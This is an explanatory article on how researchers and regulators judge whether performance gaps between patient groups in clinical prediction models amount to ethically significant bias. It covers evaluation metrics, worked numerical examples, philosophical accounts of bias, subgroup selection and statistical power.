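# Ethically significant bias in clinical machine learning: how regulators and researchers distinguish acceptable from unacceptable performance gaps

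## Clinical prediction models and how their performance is compared between groups

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk, meaning the probability that the patient has a particular disease now or will have a particular event later. The facts may be a few numbers, such as age and blood pressure, or a whole X-ray image. Medicine had such models for decades before machine learning, mostly as regression equations that statisticians fitted to patient records. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of COVID-19, though clinicians routinely use very few of them.

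The models do not work equally well for everyone. The same model may catch nine in ten cases of a disease in one group of patients and only eight in ten in another, where the groups differ in sex, age, skin tone or some other trait. Such a measured difference is called a performance gap, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Some gaps give a moral reason to correct a model or keep it out of use, but researchers and regulators disagree about which ones. Following their dispute requires some vocabulary, because "works less well" can mean several things.

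### From a risk to a decision

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as a worked example. This model estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant, which the surgeon needs to choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. Someone has to set a threshold to turn a probability, such as 14%, into a decision. The model classifies patients whose probability is at or above the threshold as high risk and the rest as low risk.

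Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for ADNEX. At that level, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one that removes a cancer, which treats the benefit of removing a cancer as nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. In general, a threshold *t* implies that the harm of a false positive is *t*/(1−*t*) times the benefit of a true positive. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (up to three for every two cancers). No statistical procedure identifies the right threshold in that range, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that medical reasons should determine the choice.

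Once a threshold is set, each patient falls into one of four categories. A true positive is ill and flagged, and a true negative is well and not flagged. A false negative is ill but not flagged, which with ADNEX means a woman with cancer gets the lesser operation. A false positive is well but flagged, which means a woman undergoes major surgery for a benign tumour. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, the 10% threshold produced 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives.

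The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes to warn staff of sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. By its developer's count, it was running in 731 hospitals in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tracked its performance across 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before the patient met the clinical criteria. The other 40% got no timely warning, and late treatment of sepsis can be fatal. Between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not develop sepsis.

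A false alarm here does little harm to the individual patient, perhaps leading to a blood test or an unneeded antibiotic. The greater harm comes from the number of false alarms. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the same model, found roughly 24 false alerts for every true one and warned of alert fatigue. Clinicians who have learned to ignore a model will also ignore it when it is right, so false positives in some patients can lead to missed cases in others.

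### The measures

The four counts yield most of the measures used to compare groups. In the table, TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, N for the number of patients and *t* for the threshold. The last column applies each formula to ADNEX, with Van Calster and colleagues' results.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the group that has the condition | (TP + FN) / N | 49% |
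| Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate) | Share of ill patients whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of well patients whom the model does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 64% |
| False positive rate | Share of well patients whom the model flags | FP / (FP + TN), or 1 − specificity | 36% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | TP / (TP + FP) | 72% |
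| Net benefit | True positives minus weighted false positives, per patient | TP/N − (FP/N) × *t*/(1−*t*) | 0.44 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random ill patient has a higher risk score than a random well one | Pairs in which the ill patient scores higher / all pairs of one ill and one well patient | 0.91 |
| Calibration, overall | Agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency | Observed cases / sum of predicted risks | 1.23 |

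Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the model is right given the patient's true condition, which nobody knows when the model runs. The doctor sees only the model's flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends heavily on prevalence, so when a disease is rare, even a good model raises mostly false alarms. Net benefit is the only measure in the table that accounts for how much each kind of error matters. For ADNEX it was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the advanced operation.

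The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks ill patients above well ones, from 0.5 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. It is convenient because it does not require a threshold, but it cannot detect some failures. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, no woman would reach the 10% threshold and the model would miss every cancer, but the AUROC would still be 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change.

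Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates, which AUROC does not. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the condition. ADNEX was not well calibrated in the test, where the women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the risks, the AUROC did not change, but at the same 10% threshold sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%.

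A model can be miscalibrated for one group and not for another. If it understates risk in women but not in men, women with the disease will fall below a shared threshold more often, even if the model ranks women among themselves as well as it ranks men. Comparing AUROC between the sexes would not reveal this problem. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model's AUROC and typical scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. This result is reassuring about ranking, but it does not show whether the alert misses more cases in one group than in another at the threshold a hospital uses.

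### Two groups, one model

A model's performance can differ between groups on one measure and be equal on another. In a made-up example, a hospital uses one model on two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 100 patients are ill, and in group B, 200 are. The model's sensitivity is 90% in A and 80% in B, but its specificity is 90% in both.

| Group A | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
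| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model misses 10 ill patients in A and 40 in B, partly because twice as many people in B are ill. Even at A's sensitivity of 90%, it would have missed 20 ill patients in B. The other 20 are missed because its sensitivity is lower in B.

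Positive predictive value is higher in group B. About 67% of flagged patients in B are ill (160 of 240), compared with 50% in A (90 of 180). This is because the illness is more common in B, not because the model is better at detecting it there. Raising B's sensitivity to 90% would widen the difference slightly, to 69% against 50%. Among patients who are not flagged, about 1% are ill in A and about 5% in B, so a reassuring result is less reliable for a patient from B.

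So the model performs worse for B than for A on sensitivity, equally well on specificity and better on positive predictive value. The pooled results for the 2,000 patients, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 90%, don't show these differences. When prevalence differs between groups, it is usually impossible to make every measure equal at once.

*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* reports similar results for a real model, which detects obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 74% in men and 65% in women, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and its positive predictive value was 13 percentage points higher in men. Obstruction was present in 57% of the men's examinations and 43% of the women's. Unlike in the made-up case, the group with more disease had both higher sensitivity and higher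 positive predictive value.

The harm from a performance gap depends on the task. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes chest X-ray models that wrongly cleared patients more often in some under-served groups, including Hispanic women, which could delay those patients' care. It also describes harm from both kinds of error in rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, where a group with more false negatives gets too little monitoring and a group with more false positives gets more unnecessary tests.

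### Who judges the gaps, and what they have to go on

A model's developer judges it first, because the developer chooses the training data and the outcome to predict and can change either before anyone else sees the product. Hospitals judge it next. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals surveyed used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% said they had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, a word with several meanings in this field. Only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias, and 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked at all. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to run local checks. Four in five hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their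 electronic health records, so many hospitals are checking software they did not design.

Device regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, decide whether a model that counts as a medical device may be sold. Civil rights enforcers apply discrimination law. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires covered US health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

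Anyone judging a performance gap needs results for each subgroup, meaning a set of patients who share a trait and whose results are reported separately. Published results of this kind are scarce. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Of these, 392 gave some breakdown of who the patients were, but only 77 (14%) gave both the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age or race, and just eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup performance than older ones.

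Walston and colleagues also calculated how low sensitivity could be in one group without changing the overall figure. One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients in its tests. If every missed case had been a woman, sensitivity among women would have been 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, which is typical for Asian patients in these datasets, sensitivity could be zero by the same calculation. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that the product comes near them, but the overall figure alone cannot rule them out.

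The public record on FDA-cleared devices is even thinner, though it is improving. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the agency's decision summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Sixty of them (8.7%) reported performance by subgroup: 49 by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone. The share rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared since. Manufacturers may hold subgroup results that never reached a public summary, but hospitals that haven't seen those results cannot use them to choose between products.

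Better reporting would supply the two tables for groups A and B, but a hospital could not tell from them whether 10 missed cases in one group and 40 in the other are a reason to withdraw the model, repair it, or keep using it because both groups do better with it than without it.

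## When a difference in performance counts as a bias that matters ethically

People usually shorten the question about groups A and B to whether the model is biased. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023) points out that computer scientists, legal scholars and ethicists often mean different things by the word, so the answer depends on who is asking. A statistician can call a model biased without implying that anyone did something wrong.

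### Three senses of "bias"

Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, trace the word "bias" to an Old Provençal term for balls that were heavier on one side and so tended to roll at an angle. Statisticians still use the word similarly, calling an estimate biased if it tends to miss in the same direction, as ADNEX did when it predicted fewer ovarian cancers than the women turned out to have. Bias in this sense need not favour any group, and it can be deliberate. Developers sometimes choose a slightly biased method because its estimates vary less from one small sample to the next.

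Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias more broadly, as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. They stress that the same thing can meet one standard and deviate from another. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the makeup of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be, which nobody can determine from the percentages alone.

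Danks and London give the example of a model that will guide how a health system allocates care. If the present allocation is unjust, a model that accurately learns it will be statistically unbiased but will help perpetuate the injustice. Developers could instead train the model on data that reflect the allocation they want, making it statistically biased in order to meet the moral standard. Legal standards can force a similar choice. If the law forbids using an input that helps predict risk, developers must accept a less accurate model to comply. Danks and London conclude that calling a model biased is uninformative unless the critic specifies the standard being used.

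The philosopher Thomas Kelly's account in *Bias* (2022) is more demanding than Danks and London's. He holds that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm, not just a convention. Danks and London could call the model's lower sensitivity in group B a bias straight away, relative to the standard of equal sensitivity across groups A and B. On Kelly's account, someone first has to show that the model ought to meet that standard.

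Even a systematic departure from a genuine norm may not be a bias. A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a person who keeps making the same mistake in logic, such as inferring that it has rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet. This person systematically breaks the rules of logic, but nobody would call them biased. Kelly defends the account against such cases partly by distinguishing a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the non-pejorative sense.

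Outside philosophy and statistics, people mostly use "bias" to mean unjust treatment. In *Not all biases are bad*, Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack (2021) distinguish an inequality in health, which is any difference between people, from an inequity, which is an unjust one. If one group dies younger than another, the difference is merely an inequality when it arises because the group's members like risky sports, but an inequity when it arises because they have worse access to clean water or doctors. Bad luck can also become an inequity, as when a footballer breaks a leg and a society that could treat it fails to do so. Pot and colleagues count a bias as a problem only if it is inequitable, meaning that it rests on, or leads to, undue discrimination or an unfair distribution of goods such as care.

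These senses overlap in practice. A statistical bias can become a moral one, as Stinson (2022) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*. ADNEX's error would be an example if it affected only one ethnic group and surgeons relied on the result.

### Official definitions, and whether the word can be neutral

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report from two international standards bodies, defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others, where treatment includes prediction. This definition is morally neutral and very broad. Lupus is more common in women than in men, so a model that correctly gives women a higher risk of lupus is biased by this definition.

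The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft guidance for device makers, includes among its strategies for addressing bias collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", with race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. The lupus model could easily pass this test, because predicting higher risks for women may be what makes it useful to both sexes. The agency's stated aim is to keep devices safe and effective for their intended use, which concerns product quality more than justice. The test is not entirely neutral, since it assumes that benefits ought to be similar, but it doesn't depend on which group has been treated badly in the past.

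Some writers want to keep "bias" as a technical term and use another word for moral judgments. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats fairness, but not bias, as something people judge against legal or ethical principles. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) argues that this won't work in public debate. When a regulator, an ethics committee or a campaigner calls an algorithm biased, listeners hear that something is morally wrong with it and that somebody must fix it, even if the speaker means only that its accuracy differs between groups.

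The paper therefore defines a morally significant bias by three conditions: the algorithm's accuracy differs between groups, using it on everyone would be wrong in at least one respect, and the difference in accuracy is what makes it wrong. It adds that anyone who holds or seeks power over others should attribute such a bias only where nobody could reasonably disagree. Few people will accept this restriction in full, because it rules out attributing the bias whenever the most permissive reasonable theory of justice would allow the algorithm's use. The point about language is more convincing, and it is a good reason to keep a separate term for the moral judgement. An ethically significant bias is a performance gap, or another systematic feature of a model, that gives a moral reason to correct, restrict or refuse the model.

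### From the gap to the verdict

Some researchers treat a performance gap as an ethically significant bias without further argument. *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023), for example, describes biased training data as leading to "unfair differences in performance" between subgroups, and aims to train models with equal error rates. An attraction of treating every systematic gap as a bias is that developers cannot explain away an awkward one.

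*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case adapted from a real algorithm. Trained graders check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist, and they catch 90% of cases both in an ethnic group called M and in everyone else. An algorithm would catch 97% of cases in M and 100% in everyone else, so it would find more disease in both groups but create a gap between them. If every gap were wrong, a hospital would do something wrong by adopting the algorithm, and could avoid that wrong by going back to graders who miss 10% of cases in both groups. Some egalitarians accept that the hospital would do something wrong, because they think any inequality is bad in one respect even when other benefits outweigh it. Many other people would see nothing wrong with adopting the algorithm.

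Now suppose that the algorithm catches only 89% of cases in group M. The gap is wider, but more importantly, members of M would do worse than with the graders. The paper argues that every reasonable theory of justice would object to using the algorithm on them. The verdict depends on how the algorithm compares with the care that M would otherwise get, which can't be determined from the gap alone.

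Danks and London treat a performance gap as evidence of a possible moral problem. They write that statistical deviations often serve as proxies for moral ones. For example, the shortage of women in aerospace engineering is a reason to ask whether something unjust keeps them out, but it doesn't establish that something does. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* cites, likewise denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. On this view, a gap needs to be explained, and whether anyone has been wronged depends on its cause.

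Starke and colleagues give two examples that show why explanations matter. Lupus is more common in women and in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent. A model given a patient's ethnicity can use this, while a model without it may miss more cases in the ethnic groups where the disease is more common. In the second example, Black Americans who see a psychiatrist about mood symptoms are much more likely than white Americans to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, and researchers attribute this partly to prejudice among clinicians. A model trained on those clinicians' records would probably learn to use race as a predictor and continue the overdiagnosis. Race predicts the recorded diagnosis in both cases, but letting the model use it seems justified only for lupus.

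But Starke and colleagues do not think developers can always tell the two kinds of case apart. The causes of both diseases are still unclear, and doctors diagnose both using criteria that the profession has agreed on and sometimes revises. No independent test can show which of the recorded diagnoses were right. If developers cannot find the explanation, a rule that requires them to wait for it does not help them decide what to do.

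Their own proposal draws on pragmatism, the philosophical tradition in which William James tied the truth of an idea to its usefulness. They would ask whether using the model makes patients better, rather than whether the training data match some objective truth. This is sensible up to a point, since a hospital can observe recoveries even where it cannot settle what schizophrenia is. But a model can be useful on average and harmful to a minority, so somebody still has to measure its usefulness for each group and decide how much difference to accept.

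### Injustice without a gap

A model can be biased even if it tests as equally accurate for different groups. The schizophrenia model could look equally accurate for Black and white patients if researchers checked it against the diagnoses in the records, because those diagnoses would contain the same mistakes as its predictions. A commercial tool with a related fault predicted patients' health care costs as a stand-in for their needs, and so selected too few Black patients for extra care.

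In those cases a better reference standard would reveal a gap. Pot and colleagues go further, arguing that an algorithm can be unjust, whether or not it is technically biased, if people use it for purposes that undermine equal respect among patients. They also discuss the rationing of ventilators in a pandemic. Suppose a model predicts survival on a ventilator equally well for rich and poor patients. Even if every prediction is correct, a hospital that gives the machines to those with the best chances will turn away more poor patients, because poverty has already damaged their health.

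Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion about criminal justice algorithms that predict whether a defendant awaiting trial is a danger to the public. Zhang argues that fairness depends on how the resulting decisions affect people's access to basic capabilities, and that in an unjust society these effects differ by race. On this view, equal accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

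One reply is that the injustice in the ventilator case lies in the rationing rule, or in the poverty, and the model only reflects it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* develops this reply with the example of Taylor Swift, who has probably benefited from prejudices about race and looks. Every concert ticket she sells adds a little to the resulting inequality, but it is hard to believe that selling tickets is wrong. An act can therefore worsen an unjust situation without being unjust itself, but this doesn't show that the ventilator model is harmless. Unlike a singer, the hospital is deciding who gets treatment and could choose another rule, so the reason to refuse the model for that purpose remains even if its accuracy can't be faulted.

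### Fair models and fair outcomes

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes model fairness from outcome fairness. Model fairness means that a model performs similarly for different groups of patients. Outcome fairness concerns disparities in the health of those groups once clinicians use the model. A model that misses more disease in one group will often leave that group sicker, but either kind of fairness can exist without the other.

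The hospital with groups A and B could have fair detection even with an unfair model. Suppose clinicians know the model is less sensitive in B, so they examine all 760 unflagged patients in that group by hand and find 20 of the 40 missed cases. The hospital has now found 90% of the cases in B, the same share as in A, but the model is as unequal as before and the staff had to do 760 additional examinations.

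A model that performs equally well for all groups can still lead to unequal care if the health service is unequal. According to Gao and colleagues, fewer than one in five rural emergency departments in Canada have their own CT scanner. A model that read CT scans equally well for rural and urban patients would still benefit rural patients less, because fewer of them have ready access to a scan. Care also depends on how clinicians use the model. If they trust it too much, the harm falls on patients for whom it is less accurate. If they ignore its warnings more readily for some patients than for others, equal sensitivity will not lead to equal care.

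Grote and Keeling (2022) argue in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that a patient has a complaint of unfairness only to the extent that the final decision is unfair. Because most clinical models advise a clinician, who makes that decision, Grote and Keeling look for unfairness in the decision rather than in the model. They therefore defend "affirmative algorithms", which work better for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones.

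Grote and Keeling discuss a case about knee pain. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s in a white British population, and the scale accounts for little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the United States report. Pierson and colleagues trained an algorithm on X-rays from a more varied group of patients, one-fifth of them Black, to predict the pain that patients themselves described. It accounted for much more of the difference in pain. Nobody has shown that the algorithm is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, but Grote and Keeling assume it is for the sake of argument and pair it with a clinician who is more accurate for white patients.

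| Who decides | Accuracy for Black patients | Accuracy for white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 70% | 90% |
| Algorithm alone | 90% | 70% |
| Average of the two judgements | 80% | 80% |
| Algorithm for Black patients, clinician for white patients | 90% | 90% |
| Clinician, who defers when unsure if the algorithm is confident | 90% | 90% |

In each of the last three rows, decisions are equally accurate for both groups even though the algorithm alone is not. Grote and Keeling reject the plan of sending Black patients to the machine and white patients to the human because they think patients could find it degrading and it would give the clinician no reason to overcome any prejudice. They prefer the last arrangement, combined with training for the clinician.

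The figures are assumptions, and some are generous. Averaging two judgements does not in general average their accuracy. Deferring when unsure works only if clinicians are unsure in the cases where they are likely to be wrong, and a clinician who wrongly believes that Black patients feel less pain may be quite confident about it. Grote and Keeling cite little evidence on how people use such advice, and it is not encouraging. In an online experiment by Green and Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessments of criminal defendants tended to give higher risk scores to Black defendants and lower ones to white defendants. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in healthcare. They have shown that a model with unequal performance can contribute to fair decisions, but a hospital that wants to rely on this would have to measure whether its decisions are fair.

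### Whose disadvantage counts

Affirmative algorithms raise the question of whether worse performance for a group that society has generally treated well is the same kind of bias. Even people who agree on everything so far disagree about this.

Hoche and colleagues say that differences across any subgroup deserve ethical consideration, even if they favour patients from disadvantaged groups, and they name Pot and colleagues and Grote and Keeling as disagreeing. Their own intensive-care model missed more cases in men than in women, and they examined that gap like any other. The reason to do so is that, whatever advantages men have elsewhere, a man whose failing circulation sets off no alarm is in as much danger as a woman in the same position.

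Pot and colleagues argue that whether a bias is wrong depends on how it relates to existing injustice. They call some biases "good" because these help to overcome inequities. For example, developers might deliberately collect more records from poor patients, or more images of dark skin for a model that detects skin disease, than those groups' share of the population would justify. The resulting dataset is statistically biased, but Pot and colleagues consider it fairer.

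Iannessi, Beaumont and Bertrand (2021), in *Letter to the editor*, object that this brings politics into medicine. They imagine a scale that reads 5 kg too low for rich people, so that doctors diagnose them as overweight less often. Someone who cared only about equal treatment could make it read 5 kg too low for poor people as well, and it would then be wrong for everyone. More practically, they worry that if developers balance the training data across the groups they have thought of, the model may get worse for groups they haven't. They also want radiologists to be told about any such correction.

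In *Reply to Letter to the Editor on "Not all biases are bad"*, Pot and Prainsack (2021) answer that they never proposed to make care worse for privileged patients, and that withholding good care from anyone would itself be inequitable. They write that some biases are inequitable because they worsen the health of people who are already disadvantaged. They would oversample only in some specific cases. Iannessi and colleagues accept a correction if it brings patients more medical benefit and the user knows about it. So the two sides are closer on practice than they sound. Developers can test whether a rebalanced dataset harms anyone, but neither side offers data on it.

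The remaining disagreement is about how a group's existing disadvantage should affect the assessment of a gap. Disadvantage can make discrimination a more likely explanation. Danks and London note that, given the history of discrimination against women at work, a statistical deviation is more likely to reflect discrimination when it disadvantages women. Disadvantage can also make a gap more serious, if harm to people who are already worse off matters more. Neither reason implies that a gap at the expense of a privileged group doesn't matter, and Hoche and colleagues themselves say that not all differences have equal ethical weight. The more defensible view is that a gap affecting any group deserves examination, and that disadvantage affects how suspicious and how urgent the response should be.

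Even then it can be hard to say whether a model adds to a disadvantage. In another version of the eye-disease case, group M makes up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists, because its members have insecure jobs and cannot easily take time off for screening. The algorithm that catches 97% of their cases and 100% of everyone else's would send more members of M to a specialist than before, but their share of referrals would fall to 7.1%. One could conclude that the algorithm helps M because more of its members are treated, or that it deepens an existing injustice because their share of referrals falls.

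### The questions a gap has to face

People on all sides of these disputes need answers to much the same questions before they can call a gap an ethically significant bias:

1. **Which groups is the comparison between, and is the gap real?** Groups A and B had 300 ill patients between them. With 30, chance could easily have produced the same difference.
2. **Which measure of performance should be equal?** The model did worse for B on sensitivity and better on positive predictive value.
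3. **What caused the gap, and can the cause excuse it?** A disease may be harder to detect in some patients, or the model may have learned from doctors' mistakes. Faulty records can also hide a gap, so this question arises even when a test finds none.
4. **How large is the gap, and how much harm does it do?** A few more missed cancers are worse than a few more unnecessary blood tests.
5. **What distribution of accuracy is fair?** Someone who knows everything about the eye-disease algorithm still has to decide whether 97% for one group and 100% for the other is acceptable when the alternative is 90% for both.

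## Which groups are compared, and whether the gap is real

A hospital can divide its patients into groups in many ways, and a model that performs evenly across one set of groups may perform very unevenly across another. Whoever picks the groups therefore partly decides what a test will find.

### Choosing the groups

Most researchers compare groups defined by traits that discrimination law protects. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 papers on bias in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic traits, mainly sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%) and age (36%). Only 19% used socioeconomic traits such as income or insurance, 14% clinical traits such as coexisting illnesses, and 5% features of the hospital or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. None looked at disability,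 which the law also protects.

Sex, race and age are sensible places to start, because people have suffered discrimination on these grounds and hospitals usually record them. But a model may also perform worse for groups defined in other ways. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a test in which FDA-cleared software for breast cancer screening performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups defined by features of the image or the disease.

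When Stanford Health Care was considering three predictive tools, its ethics review included interviews with 28 patients, clinicians and developers about whether some patients were more likely than others to come to harm. The interviewees identified eleven groups, most of them defined by clinical or socioeconomic characteristics.

| Tool | What it predicts | Groups that interviewees thought were at risk |
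|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip the test | Patients on blood thinners, with low platelet counts, on chemotherapy or on dialysis; patients with conditions such as cancer or sepsis; patients with different lengths of stay |
| HeartRead | Whether an electrocardiogram suggests a rare thickening of the heart muscle | Young Black athletes |
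| SendOff | Whether a discharged patient will be back in hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English; poor or unhoused patients; patients from outside Stanford; patients with conditions such as diabetes, mental illness or frailty |

The reasons were specific to each tool. One clinician pointed out that a patient's blood count may look stable just as doctors restart blood thinners after a bleed, which is when the patient most needs further tests. A HeartRead developer said that an electrocardiogram suggesting heart disease in someone of northern European descent could be normal in a young Black football player. Patients with limited English might return to hospital because they couldn't read their discharge instructions, but none of the 73 papers had grouped patients by language.

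These are informed worries from one health system. Mahamadou and colleagues did not measure whether the tools work less well for the eleven groups, although a developer said that earlier versions of SendOff had performed worse for patients with some of the listed conditions. Hospitals often lack the data to test the remaining groups because they don't reliably record things like unstable housing.

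Even a familiar trait such as race can be divided into groups in different ways. One study that Mahamadou and colleagues cite found 14 different sets of racial categories in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, and another found that small changes in definition can double the measured disparity.

Groups can also overlap. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the deaths with few false alarms. The score was 0.61 for all patients, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women, so separate checks by sex and by race would have understated the problem for Black women. However, this measure tends to fall as the outcome gets rarer, and 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. AUROC,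 which does not depend on prevalence in this way, was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 overall, a much smaller difference.

### Groups that an algorithm finds

Interviews identify only the groups that someone has already thought of. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to group patients, using 223,228 chest X-rays. They first trained a model to detect an enlarged heart. A second, general-purpose image model then turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering algorithm, which puts similar items together, used those numbers and the heart model's predictions to form 15 groups. The researchers built the groups on one part of the data and measured performance on another 22,281 images.

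| | Groups from recorded traits | Groups found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

Sensitivity was nearly the same for men (48%) and women (46%), but the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in one of the algorithm's groups, where men with a high body mass index were overrepresented.

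The comparison makes the method look better than it is, though. Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it tended to group together images the model had flagged. The group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%, which means the model flagged almost every image in it. Sorting any imperfect model's output this way will produce large differences in sensitivity. AUROC is a better guide because it measures ranking within a group. It differed significantly in only one of the 15 groups, the one with 98% sensitivity.

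Other results are more encouraging. When the researchers added two artificial marks to some X-rays to mislead the model, the algorithm separated all four combinations of marks without being told about them. In the real data, the researchers noticed many pacemakers in the group with the second-lowest accuracy. After they retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with pacemaker annotations rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 such images, so the gain may well be due to chance.

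Several groups matched no recorded trait, so it is hard to say which patients the model works poorly for, or why. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a hospital could still send new X-rays in these groups to a specialist. They present their method as an addition to checks by sex, age and race. That is the right role for it, because grouping similar images won't necessarily keep together patients who share a history of poor treatment.

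### Whether chance could explain a gap

The model caught 90 of 100 ill patients in group A and 160 of 200 in group B. Another sample of patients would give somewhat different counts, so the 10-point gap in sensitivity is only an estimate. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

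A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gap, which here gives about 2 to 18 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But it ranges from a gap that few people would worry about to one that might justify withdrawing the model.

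With a fifth of the patients, the model might detect 18 of 20 cases in group A and 32 of 40 in group B. The sensitivities are still 90% and 80%, but the confidence interval for the gap now runs from −8 to 28 points. Because that interval includes zero, a researcher would report no statistically significant difference.

Each group had 1,000 members, but the precision of the estimate depended only on the number who were ill, which was 100 in group A and 200 in the other group. If the disease affected one person in 100, a hospital would have to test 10,000 people from group A to find 100 cases.

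A study's power is the chance that it will detect a gap of a given size. If the true gap is 10 points, the full study has a power of about 68% and the smaller one about 19%, so about four out of five small studies would miss it. Failing to find a gap is therefore not evidence of equality. The nine-point gap between men and women in the X-ray model for obstructive lung disease, which narrowly missed significance, is compatible with both equal performance and a true gap well above nine points.

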